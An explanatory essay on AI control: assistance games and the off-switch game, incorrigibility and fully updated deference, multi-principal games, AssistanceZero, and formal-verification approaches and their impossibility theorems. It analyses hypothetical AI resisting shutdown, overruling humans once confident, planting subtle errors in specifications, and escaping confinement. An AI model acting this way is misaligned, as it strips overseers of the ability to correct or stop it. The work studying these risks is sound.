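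The idea is coherent, but it has a drawback, which the commenter recognizes. The system would have to "win" against all other systems, including humans, and many people think it unwise to aim for that. The control problem also includes keeping AI correctable, and people who hand all correction to an AI give up that part of the problem. If the AI turns out to be slightly wrong about what they want, they can no longer correct it. The handover would also deliberately cause, in one step, much of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

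### Impossible, or just not enough?

A problem with many parts can also have one part that the others depend on. Leike thinks the hard part is supervising models whose actions people no longer understand. In his view, people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than a direct solution for superintelligence. He thinks they will be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field.

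Carlsmith has a related reason to concentrate on one core problem. He most wants superintelligent AI to provide what he calls transition benefits, which include safe help with designing the next generation of AI, handling dangers from less careful developers, and governance. On this view, the many other problems are real, but people should solve the core one first and then get AI's help with the rest.

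A commenter on Leike's post raised one weakness of this plan. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistakes in small judgments, which are too common in the work for anyone to check them all. Carlsmith acknowledges another limit. His definition requires only that some people have access to the benefits. A government might have safe superintelligent advice available and never ask for it, or might use it to oppress its population.

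Preventing takeover is also a much narrower goal than preventing every harm from AI. Großmann anticipates the objection that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes. He replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society can combine into a catastrophe nobody foresaw. His reply works against the claim that alignment will prevent all catastrophes, but not against the narrower aim of preventing one that people have already identified, in which AI systems seize power against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Carlsmith's definition of the alignment problem covers only that catastrophe. He explicitly excludes voluntary handovers of power to AI from loss of control, so a society could solve the alignment problem in his sense and still go through much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

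Only two of the arguments show that anything is impossible. No single system can act on everyone's values where those values contradict each other. And if the theorems that Großmann cites apply, there is no general procedure for certifying that an arbitrary AI system is aligned in every environment, although it might still be possible to certify a particular system. Neither result rules out a single method that reliably prevents takeover. Jha and colleagues observe that almost no one wants a takeover, so disagreement about values is much less of an obstacle to preventing one.

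The experiments with groups of agents and the argument about gradual disempowerment show that such a method would not be enough. Developers would still have to test how their systems behave together, and citizens would still need a way to keep their influence over governments that no longer needed their work.

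## Assistance games: an AI that is unsure what people want

The best-known candidate for a general technical solution comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), he argues that engineers have been wrong to give machines a fixed objective to pursue as well as possible, an approach he calls the standard model of AI. He would instead build machines whose job is to give people what they want, and which start out unsure what that is.

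### Writing down the goal, or a way to find it

The standard model works for chess because the rules define winning exactly. When people specify other goals, they tend to leave something out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

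A programmer can fix the vacuum robot, but Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that this stops being true as machines become more capable, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to act early against anyone who might interfere. He notes that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. A capable machine with a fixed objective would have reason to prevent that kind of correction.

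One alternative is to specify a process for finding the goal. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed such a process in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

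Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop, visibly and safely.

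This describes a goal, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that much of the method for reaching it is missing. He calls the step that turns facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated". He also thinks the hardest part is designing a goal system that doesn't wipe out humanity by default, rather than choosing a good goal. Because the AI acts on what people would want after a great deal of growth, present-day people may have no way to check its answer.

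### Three principles and a game

Russell also directs the AI toward what people want, but he has it go on learning while it acts. He gives three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It does not know at the start what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

He intends these as guidance for developers, not as code. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The machine should give at least a tiny probability to every logically possible preference. What people do includes giving orders, making requests and leaving things alone.

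Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, had already expressed the idea mathematically. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The game has two players, a human and a robot, and specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to each player, and the probability of each next state. At every step both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and revises it as it watches the human. Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

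The robot can share the human's reward without taking on the human's desires. For example, a robot that sees people reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, choosing any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they ignore the robot, they will make two staples. A robot that starts with no idea of their preference, and assumes they are doing what is best for themselves, will conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.02 at first, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50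 of each, for a total of 51. So the person does better by choosing items that show the robot their preference than by ignoring it, and a good robot has to allow for this when it interprets what people do.

### Why an unsure robot leaves its off switch alone

A robot with a goal can have an incentive to resist shutdown even without an instinct for self-preservation because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this incentive.

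The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act, which includes disabling the switch, with an expected value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages to E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. So waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

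For example, suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action if U is −20. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving its switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

The result depends on the human's judgment. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They then allow a share 1 − e of the good actions and a share e of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This falls below 4 when e exceeds one third, and the robot does better to bypass the human.

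A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If it gives the good case a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops waiting once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more realistic human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the one-third threshold shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

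Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The trouble is that a superintelligent AI might have similar reasons for not letting adults switch it off.

### An error the robot cannot see

The off-switch result assumes that the robot has the right list of possibilities, even if it doesn't know which one is true. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets the list wrong.

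In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. The robot has the correct reward function 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, a sign error in its code makes it value the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. It therefore takes the risky action when θ is 1 in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average, whatever they do.

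Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot values shutdown less than going ahead. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot has already earned 1 by then, and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so the average is 0.9.

That works until the robot finds a route on which the human can't use the switch. Carey tries two fixes. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly the reward it expected from continuing makes it indifferent to shutting down once someone presses the switch, but its earlier behavior depends on trivial things. For example, the robot accepts the switch if avoiding it would slightly lower its reward, but avoids the switch if it could make some small use of the switch's parts.

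One reply is that the robot should have considered the possibility of a sign error. Carey answers that it would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that calculating with such a broad prior is intractable. Real systems will use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes. He writes that the theorems about uncertain robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". An off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so he wants it to depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that engineers have verified.

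Some later proposals keep the AI's uncertainty about what people want but treat shutdown separately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the assistance game that works like an emergency stop, with a value that doesn't depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can add up to another, so no amount of progress on its task would lead a robot to ignore the stop command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that in environments where an agent can tamper with its own rewards, maximizing a single reward cannot always satisfy all five standard criteria for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it and switch it off. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Both proposals are less simple than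 the original result, in which obedience followed from wanting to help.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and MIRI raise a more basic objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch game gives the robot three options, but they point out that it could also avoid being switched off, watch people until it has learned all it can about U, and then decide for itself.

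In the numerical example, this option is worth 8 if the robot can learn U perfectly without losing any value in the process. Waiting for a human who never errs is also worth 8, but waiting for one who errs 5% of the time is worth only 7.4. The robot therefore prefers to learn from people and then overrule them. If it can foresee that it will eventually know better, it has a reason to protect itself even before it finishes learning.

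If the robot is learning what people want, this might be fine, since it would make better decisions for them than they make themselves. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which the AI is not learning what people want. It has come to believe that they want the universe full of paperclips in their favorite color, but it doesn't know which color that is. When people rush to switch it off, it asks what their favorite color is, learns that it is red, kills them all, and makes red paperclips. The AI did learn from people, but it was uncertain only about the color, not about whether they wanted the paperclips.

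In an exchange included in the post, Russell objected that the paperclip AI is 100% certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want. His proposal forbids that. As long as the AI could still learn something, it would act cautiously and ask permission. As for the fourth option, "keep observing", he saw no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it might do harm, the AI has a reason to ask first.

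Yudkowsky replied that the AI can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects that further evidence isn't worth the effort of collecting it. From then on, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks that for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average would be so far from real human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. Although a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to correct, a nearly perfect one would produce an AI that won't let anyone fix the mistake.

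Russell answered the "nearly perfect" case by saying that if the AI's final goal gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still probably do far better than on their own. That is true, but it assumes that a small error in the rule leads to a small loss of value, which Yudkowsky denies. The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected.

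Giving every possible preference some probability makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the AI also needs to know how preferences lead to behavior. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that they wanted to lose. Watching more games wouldn't correct this, because the machine would take every further blunder as more evidence that the player wanted to lose. To avoid such conclusions, Russell says, the machine has to take account of how people actually think.

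Uncertainty is still useful despite this objection. An AI that knows less than people do about what they want has a reason to listen to them, which an AI with a fixed goal lacks. However, that reason weakens as the AI becomes more capable and more confident, which is when people would most need the AI to listen.

### Whose preferences?

The basic game also assumes that the human has a definite θ for the robot to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods, but argues that being unsure *which* utility function a person has is different from being unsure *whether* they have one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, the robot is looking for a utility function that doesn't exist. Russell and Großmann also see a difficulty in how people's values change. Russell asks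 whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035.

An AI that serves more than one person needs a way to combine what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximize the sum of the payoffs of the people it serves. They point out that the impossibility theorems about voting apply to this problem, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the robot.

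For instance, a robot might watch two people set a thermostat and then keep the room at the average of their choices. One wants 20°C and the other wants 24°C, so if both act honestly, the robot chooses 22°C. If the first person pretends to want 16°C, the average is 20°C and they get what they want, but they have to sit in a cold room while they pretend. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far drawbacks like this discourage people from misleading the robot. A robot that learns from what people do has an advantage here over one that only asks them, because lying in a survey has no such drawback.

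Even if everyone is honest, the robot still needs a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Adding up everyone's payoffs is one such rule, and choosing it is an ethical decision that somebody has to make before the robot starts learning. Russell lists further questions the game leaves open, such as what to do about the preferences of evil people, or of people who mainly want to have more than their neighbors.

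### How far researchers have built it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player assistance game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker. This is a great simplification, but the number of hidden states in the reduced problem is the number of world states times the number of possible θs, and planning under that much uncertainty is still very hard. For years, researchers therefore solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer.

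*AssistanceZero* (2025) is the largest advance so far. It is by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, a Berkeley team that includes Russell. They built a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point when either one does so incorrectly.

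A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant learned to do almost nothing. While it was still guessing badly, most of its attempts to place or break blocks lost points. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then get more reward by keeping the human from acting so that it could take those actions itself.

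AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules and a definition of winning. An assistant has to act without being given the human's plan or next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and searches using the predictions.

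It also needs a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated players that simply maximized their reward, but these finished 79% or more of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five real people, whom the researchers had recorded over 18 building sessions. They compared the resulting assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper:

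| Assistant | Share of the house it built (simulated human) | Actions the simulated human needed | Helpfulness rating from real players (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The real players were impressed by how the AI learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks that it had misplaced, it often removed the other wrong blocks by itself.

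This is good evidence that assistance games can produce helpful assistants in a much larger setting than before, but weaker evidence about control. The assistant could only move around, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it had no off switch to disable. The game also has an exact goal that a computer can score. In the exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky had accepted that people can train systems that appear to pursue crisp goals in crisply defined artificial environments, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for goals in the outside world.

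Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply the method to language models. The moves would be chat messages. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would also gain less by fooling the user than under the usual training on human ratings, because the judge has the task description. But the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge, so the plan depends on a judge that the assistant can't fool and on task descriptions that leave out nothing important.

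Work in 2026 has concentrated on theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) introduces a version of the game in which a human and an assistant interact repeatedly, and gives computationally efficient methods for both to learn near-optimal strategies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with the difficulty from the office supplies example, where what the robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole strategy. The person's best strategy also depends on what the robot currently believes, so each has to anticipate the other.

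### Getting developers to use it

In *If We Succeed*, Russell says that overcoming all the technical obstacles might not be enough, because developers would still have to adopt the method. He is fairly hopeful about agreement on standards, since companies have a reason to accept strict rules early: one company's failure could damage the whole industry. He thinks AI researchers first need to agree on designs for provably beneficial systems, so that governments know what to require.

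Russell is less hopeful about enforcement. A modern "Dr. Evil" could leave out the safeguards and release a badly designed system, much as criminals now release malware, which nobody has managed to stop. He mentions the ban on all intelligent machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but hopes that institutions can find a less drastic solution.

Universal adoption would not prevent every bad outcome either. People might let machines run more and more of their civilization until they could no longer manage without them. Russell thinks a machine that understood people's long-term interests might step back and make them do things for themselves. But because exertion is tiring, he expects people would be tempted to design machines that do a little more for them.

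## Proofs of safety and the theorems that limit them

An assistance game gives an AI a reason to behave well. The other serious candidate for a general technical solution is to let a powerful AI act only if engineers have a mathematical proof, or something close to one, that its actions are safe. This approach doesn't depend on the AI's reasons. The theorems that seem to show it is impossible are correct, but they rule out less than people often think.

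### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea of proving that an AI system is safe. Its co-authors include Russell and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper starts from the weakness of testing. Tests can reveal a failure but can't show that none remain, and a deceptively aligned AI might pass because it recognizes the test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares the current state of AI safety to early bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

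A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, an AI might fill a household's 100-liter water tank. Each minute it can pump in up to 8 liters, and the household draws between 0 and 5. The world model is a single formula in which the next level equals the current level, plus what the AI pumps, minus what the household draws. The formula allows any draw from 0 to 5 liters rather than predicting how much people will use, so the proof has to work for every amount in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way in general, because a model that predicted people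 accurately would itself be a very advanced AI.

The specification is that the water level must stay between 10 and 100 liters. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep pushing for more. This requirement rules out a specification such as "as much water as possible."

Suppose the controller pumps 8 liters each minute if the level is 90 or less, and otherwise pumps nothing. If the level is between 10 and 90, then a minute later it will be at most 98 and at least 10 + 8 − 5 = 13. If it is above 90, it can't rise, and it can't fall below 85. Either way the level is still in the permitted range, so the same argument applies to the next minute and every minute after that. This proof covers every possible pattern of baths and showers, forever, which no amount of testing could do.

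The household could instead use a large neural network that is good at predicting when electricity will be cheap. A small program can check each amount the network proposes, reject any that might take the level out of range, and use the simple rule for that minute instead. The tank then stays within its limits whatever the network proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise let the AI affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved, so their approach could work even with an AI that nobody can interpret.

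They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets | A hand-written formal definition that covers safety broadly |
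| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it is imprecise. If the chance that it is still wrong is at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute gives a guarantee of 99.86% over a day and 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they verify it again. The time limit helps only if somebody checks the world model during that period.

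### Why no checker can be right about every program

The best-known argument that containment is impossible is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). The paper defines containment as a strategy that stops a machine if it is going to harm people and otherwise lets it act. This requires a checker that can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will cause harm.

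Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

In the case of the water tank, the proof goes like this:

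1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I without touching the pump, and then floods the house.
3. The new program floods the house if T stops, and never does if T runs forever.
4. A perfect flood-checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

For instance, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The checker would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a question in number theory, to know whether the house will flood.

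Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. It implies that there is no general way even to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Their argument assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one operation that harms people.

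### A trilemma for verifiers

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether AI systems that can carry out any computation are aligned. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through everything they might do, but this doesn't help much because the problem is NP-hard even for ordinary feedforward neural networks. Agarwal groups today's language models with these networks because they have limited context and numerical precision.

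A common type of feedforward network consists of units that either pass on a positive signal or output zero. 300 such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a verifier may have to consider many of them. "NP-hard" means that no method is fast in every case, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

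Agarwal turns these results into a trilemma. He argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness (it never approves an unsafe system), completeness (it approves every safe one) and tractability (it finishes in a reasonable time), but not all three. He classifies current alignment evaluations, such as red-teaming and benchmarks, as lacking soundness.

Part of the argument is that testing can't always distinguish a safe controller from an unsafe one. Suppose the tank's controller pumps 8 liters whenever the level is at or below some cutoff. It is safe if the cutoff is no higher than 92. A tester who tries levels of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 can't distinguish a cutoff of 91, which is safe, from one of 94, which can flood the house, because both controllers pump at 90 and neither pumps at 100. A tester who refuses to risk approving an unsafe controller has to reject both.

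But someone who opens the controller's code can read the cutoff. The same is true of Agarwal's own example, a classifier with one adjustable number. This part of his trilemma applies to verifiers that learn about a system only from its outputs. A verifier that can examine the system's internals still faces the computational difficulty, which is serious for large networks.

Agarwal also ran a small experiment, training a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, sound verifier, which follows whole ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs, certified areas of up to 49% of the region but returned "inconclusive" for areas of 64% or more. Real errors in the network may partly explain the inconclusive results, since it was correct at only 95% of the points on a test grid.

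Filters face related limits: *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025)

 is an apt title, because in some settings no efficient filter outside a model can reliably screen out harmful prompts or outputs.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, citing support from several fields.

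One of Yampolskiy's logical arguments concerns the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys it is disobeying, and an AI that disobeys it is obeying, so no AI can follow every possible order. That is true, but no human employee could follow this order either, and an AI could report that it makes no sense. Yampolskiy also draws on undecidability results, including the one by Alfonseca and colleagues, and notes that they prove undecidability "only for arbitrary programs".

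Much of the rest is informal. On boxing, he cites other researchers who think nobody can keep a powerful AI confined for good. He also introduced the term "unverifiability" for the limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes his original usage as broad and informal, and tries to give the term a precise meaning.

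The informal arguments could still be right. An AI might well talk its way out of a box, and that worry is about systems people may build, whereas the theorems are about all possible programs. But the worry is a forecast, so it has to be supported by evidence about people and machines, and the theorems don't make it any more certain.

### Checkable systems and cautious checkers

Engineers choose which programs to build, so they don't need a checker that is right about every program. If a programming language allows only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, engineers can know that every program in it stops without solving the halting problem. Even Großmann acknowledges that the theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

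People can often settle particular cases even for unrestricted programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best one they knew with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines of that size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, but there is still no method that works for machines of every size.

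A developer can also supply a proof of safety along with the program. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack and then confirming that it is a needle, and note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. A regulator could then refuse any system submitted without a valid proof, and would never have to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe.

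The other way around the theorems is to let a checker answer "unknown" and have operators treat that answer as a refusal. The program that guards the tank works this way. If the level is 95, it rejects a proposal to pump 8 liters, although this would be harmless if somebody drew 5 liters in the same minute. It also handles the program from the halting proof. It will reject the command that would flood the house whether or not T ever stops, so it keeps the household safe without anyone having to solve the halting problem.

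Caution can make a system less useful. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed sound verifier will fail to certify some compliant systems once they are complex enough. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues further that people can certify that a system will stay safe only if it is no longer general. The tank example suggests a partial answer, which is to limit what the AI can do without limiting what it can think about. The network behind the guard can be as general as its designers like, but it can affect the tank only by choosing one number a minute.

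Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which are too open-ended for such restrictions. This objection is stronger than the one based on the halting problem, because whether a public health plan harms people depends on almost everything that happens afterward, while the commands that flood a house are easy to list.

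One way to keep some of the benefits is to let an AI work out a solution freely and then hand over a smaller program that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among several research programs on guaranteed safety. To illustrate the limits, it notes that a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't write down how they recognize their mother's face.

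### Proof has become cheap

Until recently, the labor required was reason enough to doubt the whole approach. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 operating system kernel, the standard example, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, nobody was going to verify most ordinary software, let alone an advanced AI.

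In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that the language model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Smith (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) puts the output at 180 million lines. A month earlier, Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, largely autonomously.

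People can trust these proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested code never would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 starting points for tests and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a complete proof for a program on x86 processors, which are much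 more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

Proving that a library gives the right answers, and not only that it never crashes, requires a definition of "right". OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, follows its published technical standard. A similar proof that an AI is safe would need a standard for safe AI, which does not exist.

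### What the proof takes for granted

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to getting the specification and the world model right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, make this point about ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

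Both kinds of error are easy to make with the tank. If the household specifies only that the tank must never overflow, a controller that never pumps satisfies the specification. If the level sensor sticks at 60, a controller with a valid proof will keep pumping until the house floods, because the world model assumed that the sensor reading matches the actual level and the proof checker cannot detect that this is false.

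For an AI that deals with people, both parts are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Harm" is vague, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. A simpler stand-in for harm might work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimizes against it. The disagreements about human values described earlier add to the problem. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

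They reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that AI can help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two drafts give different results. And if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, they argue, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against them.

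The last reply has two weaknesses. An attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's model of the world might also be accurate but not in a form people could read and audit.

AI help with specifications also creates a new risk. A proof checker would reject a false proof, but it can't compare the specification or the world model with what people meant, so a deceptive AI would do better to put a subtle error in either one. People would therefore still need another reason to trust the AI, or enough time and skill to check its work.

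### One strong layer

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend proof as one of several methods, including cheaper ones such as testing, and they note that technical solutions are not enough unless everyone implements them. They expect narrower successes to be useful even if the most ambitious versions of the approach fail. Examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

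Public funding has gone in a similar direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple has been a program director, has backed a program called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the program aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. In this work, AI mainly does the verifying. The program's theoretical projects are still meant to provide languages for verifying AI systems later, but several of them have closed, and the funding currently open is for cybersecurity.

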